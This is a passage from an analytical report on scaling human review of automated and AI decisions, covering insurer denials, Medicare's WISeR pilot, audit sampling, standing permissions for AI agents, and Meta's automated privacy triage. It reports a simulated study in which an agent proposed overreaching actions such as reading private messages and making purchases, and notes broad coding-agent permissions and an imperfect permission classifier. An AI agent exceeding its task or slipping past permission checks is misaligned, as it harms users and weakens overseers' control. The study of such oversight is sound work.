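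A doctor who signs 50 denials without opening a file would break these rules, but the denials would look the same as those signed after a careful review. California also requires insurers to give clinical reasons for a denial, which helps patients who appeal, but software can print the same reason on 50 letters. The state's maximum times for decisions protect patients from long waits but give a short-staffed insurer another reason to hurry.

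Several other states have specified the doctor's task more closely:

- Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually and use independent judgment, according to the American Medical Association. Earlier drafts focused on AI, but the final law applies whatever software the insurer uses.
- Indiana's HB 1271 bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for "downcoding", which means paying a claim as if it were for a cheaper service, unless a professional reviews the patient's medical record, according to Holland & Knight (2026).
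- Utah's SB 319, effective in 2027, forbids reviewers to rely solely on recommendations from any other source, as the National Law Review describes.

The word "individually" in Arizona's law seems to rule out signing in batches, and Indiana's law specifies what the reviewer must read. None of these provisions sets a minimum review time or requires a record showing that the doctor opened the file. According to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions*, a Louisiana bill would go further by requiring a physician to review all the medical records and sign each denial, and by letting the state audit insurers' AI systems. The visible evidence of the physician's review would still be a signature.

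Washington and Maryland rely more on data. Washington requires annual reporting on AI-aided denials. Maryland requires quarterly reports of all adverse decisions, and its insurance commissioner can investigate large increases, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. Tracking increases could expose an insurer that introduces a system like PxDx, but one that has denied claims this way for ten years would show no increase.

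A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but doctors could easily evade it by leaving a file open while doing something else. A better rule would make insurers report how many denials each doctor signs per hour and how often the doctor opens the medical record. This would cost little, since Cigna already sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of their PxDx cases. A regulator who saw that one person had signed 121,000 denials in two months would know something was wrong without judging any individual case. Regulators could also submit test claims that fail the software's check but that the medical record plainly justifies, and count how many the doctors deny.

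State laws may not last either. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a Trump administration proposal to override many state AI laws with federal AI policy. A law like Arizona's, which regulates doctors' decisions without mentioning AI, might be less likely to be overridden.

### Medicare adds approval before treatment

Medicare is the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, doctors usually treat patients first and bill afterward. Staff manually review less than 1% of claims, before or after payment, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditors. Prior authorization, or approval before treatment, was rare. In fiscal 2023, it was used for 3.1 million of 1.2 billion claims, or about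 one in 400, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025).

Paying claims before reviewing them is quick for patients and cheap to run, but doctors who are paid per service have a reason to provide too many. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, therefore began a six-year pilot called WISeR in January 2026. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, where 6.4 million people have Medicare. For about a dozen kinds of treatment, such as steroid injections for back pain and knee surgery for arthritis, doctors can ask a private contractor for approval in advance. If they don't ask, the contractor reviews the claim after treatment but before payment.

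The contractors use AI to process requests. Software may approve a request by itself, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) makes a reasonable case for trying prior approval in traditional Medicare. It cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. After an earlier program required approval for certain outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery, spending on them fell from $51 million to $35 million per half-year. Another program required approval for routine ambulance rides, and evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. But patients who are denied an ambulance ride can reach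 a clinic in other ways, so the ambulance finding may not apply to surgery.

### WISeR's first months

Use of the targeted treatments fell quickly. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) summarizes Neprash and Barnett's comparison of the six states with the rest of the country. Over the first six months, patients in those states received 15% fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere predicted, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

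Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that use of untargeted services didn't change significantly, which makes a general fall in treatment an unlikely explanation. The data weren't limited to Medicare patients, so the effect on those patients may have been larger. Nobody knows yet how much of the care that patients didn't receive was wasteful. Some of it may only have been delayed, which would fit the narrowing gap.

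Delays were long. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records, found one request left unanswered for 83 days, although contractors were supposed to respond within three. In February, the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Sixteen hospitals in Washington state reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. CMS sent warning letters to four of the six contractors within three months. The contractors that replied mostly blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

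Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS a month before launch that its software wasn't ready. CMS refused to delay, so Innovaccer planned to approve all requests without checking them until the software worked, calling this "the only path available". This was probably the least harmful way to miss the deadline, since it left patients no worse off than before the pilot.

In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites The Washington Post. Physicians therefore reversed about 22 of every 38 initial refusals. They evidently did more than sign off on refusals, unlike the reviewers in PxDx, but the first pass must also have been poor at identifying bad requests. The figures cover one state for a short time and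 don't show whether the remaining 16% were rightly refused.

In June, members of Congress asked for data that would help answer that question, including how many refusals doctors appealed and how many were overturned. Their letter, published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), also mentions doctors waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone in connection with clinical discussions. A right to talk to the reviewer is less useful if doctors have to give up a morning's appointments to use it.

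### Contractors who earn more by refusing

The main objection to WISeR is to how CMS pays the contractors. They earn a share of the spending they prevent, whereas CMS reimburses Medicare's regular claims processors for the cost of their reviews. HFMA quotes the American Hospital Association's complaint that a share of 10% to 20% creates a "perverse incentive to deny care".

If a treatment costs $1,000 and the contractor's share is 15%, the contractor earns $150 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. The contractor loses the $150 if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal. It gets at most one payment per patient for each service and must cover the cost of handling repeat requests. CMS audits decisions, reduces pay for inaccurate or late ones, and can expel a contractor.

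The pay reductions look too small to deter wrong refusals. EFF found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5% to 10%. A contractor that correctly refuses 1,000 of these treatments earns $150,000. If it wrongly refuses 200 more and nobody overturns them, it earns $180,000 before the reduction and at least $162,000 after it. The wrong refusals therefore earn it at least $12,000 more, unless CMS notices and imposes a harsher penalty.

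Appeals are also a weak safeguard because a doctor can appeal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. A patient who can't risk the bill may never have the treatment, and then there is nothing to appeal. Audits after payment can also create bad incentives if the auditor profits from finding errors. DLA Piper notes that Medicare once paid auditors a share of what they recovered, which led to many denials and a large backlog of appeals.

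GAO ruled in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. A Senate motion to take up a repeal failed 46–50 in July. The temporary law that funds the program expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents may try to end the pilot through the next spending bill.

### What a random sample can detect

Medicare could instead keep paying first and audit better. An audit needs far less labor than approving every treatment because it can use a sample. If a share p of plans is harmful, a randomly chosen plan is harmless with probability 1 − p. All n plans in a random sample are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample contains at least one harmful plan is

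1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of plans that are harmful | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

A random sample of 300 plans is as informative about a million plans as about 10,000, because the total hardly matters when it is much larger than the sample. A state regulator could have picked 300 of Cigna's 300,000 denials at random and had a doctor spend ten minutes on each, for a total of 50 hours. If 1% of the denials were wrong, the sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one wrong denial.

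The auditor also has to recognize the error. If auditors catch only half of the harmful plans they review, p in the formula becomes p × 0.5, and the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 at p = 1% drops from 95% to 78%.

An audit of a sample also finds only the errors in that sample. If 1% of 300,000 denials are wrong, there are 3,000 errors, and an audit of 300 denials would find about three. The other 2,997 patients benefit only if someone uses the result to find them or to change the system, just as an accurate sample of Lavender's names did not help the people Lavender had wrongly marked. Finding the other patients may be feasible for a rule like PxDx, because a mistake in its list affects every claim with the same two codes, so a computer can find the rest once an auditor has found one.

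Small samples are less suitable for judging individual doctors. WISeR exempts doctors from review if contractors approve at least 90% of their requests, with a minimum of ten requests, according to the National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). A doctor whose requests each have an 84% chance of approval, the Texas average after physician review, would reach that 90% threshold on ten requests about half the time.

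### Deterrence

Audits can also prevent errors by making people afraid of being caught. A person who cares only about money will avoid a bad plan if

a·d·F > g

where a is the chance of an audit, d the chance that the auditor recognizes the problem, F the penalty and g the gain from getting away with it. Suppose a clinic makes $500 from an unnecessary injection and Medicare audits 1% of claims. If the auditor always recognizes the problem, the penalty must exceed $50,000. Merely having to repay the $500 would cost the clinic $5 on average, which deters nobody. Auditing 5% of claims would bring the necessary penalty down to $10,000.

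WISeR, by contrast, sets a at 100% for the treatments it covers, so refusing to pay is enough to remove the gain. This may explain part of the fall in injections, since a doctor who expects a refusal may not bother to ask. WISeR can also discourage requests for necessary treatment if the burden of the paperwork outweighs the profit.

A fine can't deter a billing program or an AI agent, so it has to fall on a person or company able to correct the software. That party must also be able to pay. If a small company's agent could cause $50 million of damage, a $50 million penalty would deter the company little more than a smaller one that would still bankrupt it. Staff under pressure may also give less weight to a penalty that could arrive next year than to the immediate consequences of missing today's deadline.

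Even a perfect deterrent wouldn't prevent honest mistakes, and a penalty doesn't repair the harm they cause. Medicare can demand its money back for an unnecessary injection, but it can't undo an unnecessary operation or the six weeks a patient spent in pain waiting for a necessary one.

### Apache's two rules

The Apache web server project, whose volunteers have maintained one of the internet's main server programs since the 1990s, uses both kinds of review. Under "review then commit", a change enters the shared code only after three qualified developers approve it and none vetoes it. Under "commit then review", a trusted developer adds the change immediately and the project emails it to the other developers. Any of them can object, and if one gives a justified veto, the author must remove the change.

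Rigby, German and Storey studied the project's emails and code records in *Open Source Software Peer Review Practices* (2008). They found that under both rules developers reviewed small, self-contained changes early and often, and that a few experts chose for themselves which changes to examine. They judged this efficient and effective. A later study by Rigby and colleagues found similar habits in other large open-source projects.

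The comparison can't show that reviewing changes afterward catches as much, because the project allowed this for developers it already trusted. A lack of replies to a change is also hard to interpret, since several experts may have read it and found nothing wrong, or nobody may have read it.

Apache's developers limited the risk by using "commit then review" mainly for the development version, where removing a bad change is easy. Changes to the stable versions that the public runs generally need approval first. The developers based the rule on how much damage an error could do before someone removes it. The same consideration made merging first reasonable for OpenAI's test product.

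The method also depends on having enough willing reviewers. Apache's reviewers could keep up because people wrote the changes and kept them small. If agents submitted 50 times as many changes, most would probably be committed and never reviewed. Assigning a random sample to named reviewers would at least show how many bad changes were getting through.

### When an audit can replace approval

An audit afterward can replace approval of AI-generated plans if the errors are reversible, frequent enough to appear in a sample, and recognizable to an auditor. Paying suppliers' invoices is a good candidate. Suppose an agent pays 10,000 invoices a month, 1% of them wrong by an average of $200. Approving every invoice at $5 each would cost $50,000 and prevent at most $20,000 of errors. Auditing 300 would cost $1,500 and have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The company could then look for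 other errors with the same cause and ask the suppliers for refunds.

When an agent works fast, the timing of the audit matters even if errors are reversible. If it issues 1,000 refunds an hour and 1% are wrong, up to 240 bad refunds can go out before a daily audit and up to 1,680 before a weekly one. Some of that money will be unrecoverable. An automatic cap on the total refunded can limit the loss until the audit.

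Leaked passwords fail the first condition, and rare disasters fail the second. If one plan in 10,000 would delete a company's customer records, an auditor would have to sample about 30,000 plans to have a 95% chance of finding one. By then, the company would probably have learned of the problem without the auditor.

The third condition is easy to overlook because some errors leave no trace in the records auditors normally examine. If a contractor refuses a necessary injection, there may be no bill. Auditors who sample only paid claims will find overpayments, such as those for unnecessary injections, but miss every patient who went without care. To catch these errors, they would also have to sample refusals and contact some of the patients.

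This suggests that insurers should treat paying a claim differently from refusing a treatment. They can pay most small claims at once and audit a sample, because they can recover the money. A doctor should read the patient's file before an insurer refuses a treatment. WISeR's rules make this distinction by letting software approve a request but not refuse one. However, CMS pays its contractors only for the refusals.

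## Approving a whole class of actions in advance

Under a standing authorization, someone reviews a description of a kind of action, and every later action that fits the description goes ahead without a reviewer. Like an audit, this avoids delay, but the review comes before the actions instead of after them.

Approving a whole class of actions in advance can make review very cheap. If a manager spends ten hours, at $80 an hour, on a rule that covers 10,000 refunds, review costs eight cents a refund and doesn't delay any of them.

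Suppose a hotel chain lets an AI agent refund any guest who was charged twice, up to $300. The rule may be wrong because it includes guests who have already recovered the money through their bank, so the agent would follow it correctly and still pay them again. Or the rule may be right and the agent may misapply it, for example by mistaking charges for two separate nights for a duplicate. Rereading the rule would help with the first problem but not the second.

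The Patriot missile system's software made both kinds of error in 2003. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending Tornado jet, and it classified a false track as a ballistic missile.

### Writing rules, then approving anyway

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people can control an agent with rules they write themselves. In August 2026, 113 Americans from outside the software industry each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

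One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They could let the agent act automatically, make it ask first, or never allow the action. Five required actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

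| | Approve every action | Model decides what to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching requests that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-based design, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time.

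Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically. If they had approved each kind of request as often as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreaching actions, nearly the same share as that group did.

Participants seldom made advance decisions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well such decisions work. When they did, the resulting 26 rules blocked 31 of the 46 overreaching actions they covered. Under "ask" rules, participants refused 66 of 199 overreaching actions. "Never" rules also blocked required actions, but only 11 of the group's 385.

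Private information was the easiest category to decide in advance, since none of the day's tasks required access to it. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". If everyone had chosen "never", the group would have blocked another 36 overreaching actions without losing any useful ones. Participants didn't know this when they wrote their rules, so they had a good reason to put off the decision. But they decided differently when the requests came, approving 24 of the 56 that matched an example to which they had earlier answered "never".

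The results also don't support the hope that people read more carefully when they see fewer requests. The second group saw 10 requests instead of 18 and approved a slightly larger share of the overreach. The study took only about 11 minutes, though, so it wasn't a good test of fatigue.

Yan initially assigned participants at random but later recruited 19 more for the rules group alone. Without them the shortfall was 25.0 points, so they don't explain it. A bigger limitation is that nobody's money or messages were at stake. "Overreach" also meant only that an action went beyond the task, and some of these actions were arguably helpful. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm their flight did so. Excluding that request, the rules group still approved 61% of overreaching requests, compared with 32% in the first group. The experiment doesn't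 show why the rules group approved more. Writing rules may have reassured people, but participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

Yan had assigned each action in the simulated day to a category beforehand, so the simulation didn't have to determine whether an action fit a rule. A real product would need software to do that. Yan built a version in which a model reads a tool's name and description and decides what the tool can do. In a test of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

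### Rules that permit almost anything

Developers who use coding agents have been much readier to approve actions in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, but these may be shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with a rule allowed practically any command. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of all users did. Either way, Anthropic says the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

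Many of these users may not have realized how much they were permitting. A typical broad rule allows every command that begins with "python". The rule looks narrow because it names a single program, but that program can run any code, including code that deletes a folder or uploads a password. The computer applies the rule without error, but the rule is flawed because it specifies the program instead of what the program will do.

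Yan's participants also wrote their rules before the agent had interrupted them, whereas a developer may have approved similar commands dozens of times that day. In Claude Code, a user can create a rule by clicking "don't ask again" on a request. The user is trying to get back to work at that point, so it is a bad time to consider what else the rule would allow. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

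### Approving next year's software today

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a much more careful form of standing authorization for medical devices containing AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change generally requires a new submission, which is a poor fit for software that its maker could improve every few months.

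Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in 2022 to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that it contain:

- A description of each planned change, including how the device's performance will differ and whether the update will be automatic.
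- A protocol for making and testing each change. It covers the data, the retraining method, the results the new version must achieve, and how the maker will update devices and inform users.
- An assessment of the risks and benefits of each change and of all the changes together.

The FDA reviews all this once. The manufacturer can then make any change the plan describes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from more types of scanner, and tuning the device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. If the new version fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record this and leave the device as it was.

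One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. A version that passes this test can go straight into use. If retraining also enables the software to predict instability before it begins, the maker can't advertise that ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no test for it.

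A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the maker doesn't test it as the protocol specifies. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The maker then needs to file a new submission, as it would for nearly any revision of the plan itself. Selling a device with unauthorized changes can lead to seizure or a court order.

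The FDA therefore reviews the description, while the maker decides whether each change fits it. The maker wants to release the update, so this arrangement would be weak if fit were a matter of opinion. Choosing tests and their required results in advance leaves less room for wishful judgment. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update of this kind to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data the maker hadn't used for training, and do no worse than the old version in any of the subgroups tested.

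Few makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices it identified as authorized by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had one (5.4%), according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 (16.7%). Inconsistent records may explain some of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans, and for nine of them the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary. Use may be growing, since the FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025.

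Dabek and colleagues couldn't identify what discourages makers. Makers may, like Yan's participants, find it hard to commit to a decision about cases nobody has seen yet. A maker that doesn't know how its next model will work can't specify the test that model must pass. The European Union's AI Act also exempts changes that a maker defined at the first assessment, but it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A vaguer definition would be easier to write, but it would let through more changes that nobody had considered.

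The FDA has refused to go further and exempt a maker's later products from premarket review on the basis of an earlier clearance. In April 2026 it rejected a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt certain radiology software on conditions of this kind, and suggested change control plans instead. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's evidence. In one category of this software, the FDA had first put on hold every application that it cleared over several years, partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of these applications came from makers with an earlier authorization. This is a strong argument against treating one clearance as approval for a whole class of products.

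### Engagement conditions set before a battle

Rules of engagement state when troops may use force and against whom, and they preserve a unit's right to defend itself. The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules for American forces, and commanders can request further permissions for a particular operation. Officers lower down can tighten the rules but can't loosen them on their own authority. The rules generally remain in force until whoever issued them changes or cancels them.

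An air defense commander can also set a weapons control status. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defense or on a direct order. By setting the status, the commander decides in advance whether crews may fire at an aircraft nobody can identify, which is the case where it is hardest to judge whether a target fits the approved class. The American Mind's commentary *Machines Under Command* argues that autonomous weapons should operate under the same statuses and that the commander who sets one "owns the consequences".

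Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, can use a computer to apply preset conditions for engaging targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with Patriot among the systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. The Navy calls such conditions "doctrine". A hypothetical example is to engage any object within 20 miles that is approaching at more than 300 miles an hour and doesn't answer a friend-or-foe query.

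A ship's own crew helps write the conditions under which its combat system reacts automatically. The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for manuals on Navy combat systems, describes crews entering this doctrine by hand to choose the system's automatic reactions. It also requires the manuals to help crews develop the doctrine by explaining what the system can and can't do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic modes. Crews can activate the conditions when they expect an attack and deactivate them afterward. The conditions in use are secret, so outsiders can't tell how often anyone reexamines them.

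Preset conditions are reliable only if the computer applies them using accurate information. If a ship's friend-or-foe equipment is faulty and the crew doesn't know it, as on the Gettysburg, a returning American jet could meet all three conditions in the example.

American policy allows this kind of advance approval. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the often-cited requirement for a human in the loop doesn't exist. But the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and limits how far an approval extends. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

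### Keeping a permission narrow

The hotel chain could make its refund rule much safer by limiting it to payments with the same booking number, date and amount, which a program can check, and by excluding any guest with an open bank dispute. It could also cap total refunds at $5,000 a week and have the rule expire after 13 weeks. Even if every refund were a mistake, the chain would then lose at most $65,000 before someone had to review the rule again.

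Narrow rules leave more cases for people to decide. Yan suggests that software could watch for repeated approvals and propose a specific rule, such as allowing messages to one colleague while still asking about new recipients. A user can judge a rule like this more easily than one covering all messages. But if the user gave the earlier approvals without thinking, the new rule would make that mistake permanent.

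Expiry dates also help, because nobody otherwise has a reason to revisit a rule that causes no interruptions. That is how Citigroup's looser trading threshold from March 2020 stayed in place for more than two years. Reviewers may start renewing rules automatically, so they should see a random sample of the actions each rule allowed, including some that went wrong, if any did.

A rule should also specify what would suspend it before it expires. For the hotel, this might be a new payment system or a doubling of refunds in a week. The public summaries of radiology devices with change control plans lack this kind of information, with no mention of continuous monitoring or of how far performance must drift before the maker retrains the software.

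When something suspends a rule, the agent could ask its user for permission to continue, but participants in Yan's rules group approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. Where waiting does little harm, as with refunds, it is safer for the agent to refuse until the person responsible for the rule has reviewed it. A ship under missile attack can't wait, so its crew has to decide beforehand what to do if the friend-or-foe equipment fails.

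Loosening a rule should be harder than tightening it, because people in a hurry will want to loosen it. Rules of engagement and change control plans both work this way. Under a change control plan, a maker can skip a planned change but needs the FDA's approval to add one. In Claude Code, by contrast, a developer can permit a whole class of commands with the same click that dismisses a permission prompt.

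## Sending only risky plans to people: Meta's product reviews

A standing authorization covers actions that someone described in advance. Under triage, a person or program rates the risk of each plan as it arrives, and only the riskier plans go to a human reviewer. If the ratings are right, this shortens the queue without reducing the time spent on dangerous plans. But rating a plan is also a form of review, and it is usually done quickly.

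Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses triage on a large scale. It reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to Meta's *Privacy progress update*.

### What the FTC order requires

Meta can't legally drop its privacy reviews. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) then required the company to conduct a privacy review before introducing any new or modified product, service or practice, and to record the decision.

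The order contains a simple form of triage. If a change poses a "material risk" to users' information, Meta must also write a report on the data involved, the risks, and any known safeguards it chose not to use. The order's examples include completely new products, material changes in how Meta uses or shares data, products directed to minors, and anything involving health, financial or biometric information.

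An outside assessor examines the whole program every two years for 20 years. Meta chooses the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. The assessor has to identify the evidence, such as sampling and testing, behind each finding and can't rely mainly on what Meta's managers say.

The review requirement doesn't specify a human reviewer, so an automated review might satisfy it if the software really assesses the risks. The order also covers only users' information, so it doesn't require Meta to review other risks, such as a new feature spreading violent content.

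### Instant decisions

Allyn and Bond (2025), who had seen internal documents, reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, a team could not release an update to billions of users until risk assessors approved it. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then verifies that it has met those requirements.

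People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or whose teams want more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it was auditing automated decisions on projects that no human had assessed. But the documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Changes in these areas can be minor, so the two accounts don't strictly conflict, but deciding which changes are minor takes some judgment.

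Current and former employees doubted that product teams would exercise that judgment well. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. A former executive expected more harm to reach the public before anyone noticed it. Meta says on its progress page that privacy is a core part of engineers' performance evaluations, which would reduce the incentive to hurry, but doesn't say how much weight privacy gets against speed.

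Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality needs to use more AI, because "humans can only do so much in a period of time". She added that people still have to check the systems.

### Fewer reviewers, and little public evidence

If the same reviewers had to read 180 plans a month instead of 1,800, they could spend ten times as long on each. Meta used at least part of the time saved to cut jobs. In October 2025 Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff in the risk organization that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did", according to People Matters. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the affected teams seemed to be the ones responsible for complying with the FTC settlement. Outsiders don't know how many reviewers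 remain, so they can't calculate whether each risky plan now gets more time or less.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) is Meta's fullest account of the new system. Experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. AI now completes much of this paperwork and looks for problems in product proposals and in code during development. In most cases it does a "first pass", while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the newest and most serious issues. Meta intends manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

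Scanning the code improves on relying on a questionnaire, because it can find things the team left out. But Protti doesn't say how many of the AI's decisions the experts check or how often they find mistakes, and he gives no figures for the better outcomes he reports.

Neither the FTC nor an assessor appears to have published a judgment on the automated reviews. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaching the order and proposed adding restrictions. Meta denied any violation in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) and called the move a "political stunt". Since then the two sides have mostly argued about who may change the order. An appeals court revived Meta's challenge in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports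 that in April 2026 the government asked a court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the FTC from reopening the order. A lawyer for Meta has told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

A separate settlement may produce more evidence. On 26 August 2026 Meta settled claims about teenagers' online safety with 51 states and territories. According to Protiviti's *Beyond Meta* (2026), the agreement includes ten years of commitments on Facebook and Instagram, with independent audits and public reporting of the findings. Public reporting matters because when the FTC and Facebook released the first assessment under the FTC order to the news service MLex, they blacked out the specific weaknesses. But auditors who check whether Meta has kept its promises about teenagers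 won't necessarily test how well its software rates the risk of new features.

### Who rates the risk

A team that rates the risk of its own plan does part of the reviewer's job. This partly merges planning and review, even if an independent expert examines every plan the team rates as risky. The team also gains from a low rating because it can launch sooner, while users bear most of the harm if that rating is wrong.

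A team can answer every question truthfully and still get the wrong risk rating. Suppose an app already collects users' phone contacts to help them find friends, and a team wants to use the same contacts to choose advertisements. If the questionnaire asks whether the feature collects new data, the team can truthfully answer no. The risk comes from the new use, so an AI system that receives only the answers would probably miss it. The FTC order requires a full written report when the use of data changes materially, but someone still has to recognize that the change is material.

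Protiviti, the consulting firm that carried out the first FTC assessment, found that product teams run the day-to-day controls in nearly all effective privacy programs, according to MLex. But it found that Facebook still needed to "fully establish and mature" independent standards and oversight. The assessment came before the automation, which gave product teams more of the decisions.

Claude Code's auto mode mostly avoids this problem because fixed rules, not the agent, determine which actions go to the classifier. Such rules are harder to write for product features, since a small change to a ranking formula can matter more than a new screen.

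### When triage lets less harm through

Let u be the share of harmful plans that the first step wrongly rates as low-risk, and m the share of the remaining harmful plans that human reviewers miss. If nobody checks the low-rated plans, the share of harmful plans that gets through is

u + (1 − u)·m

Suppose reviewers who have to read every plan are so overloaded that they miss 80% of the harmful ones. Now suppose triage wrongly clears 10% of harmful plans, but the reviewers, with fewer plans to read, miss only 20% of the rest. Triage then reduces the share of harmful plans that get through from 80% to 28% (10% + 90% × 20%), even though some of them now get no human review.

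With those miss rates, triage does worse than reviewing everything only if u exceeds 75%. In general the break-even point is

u = (m₀ − m₁) / (1 − m₁)

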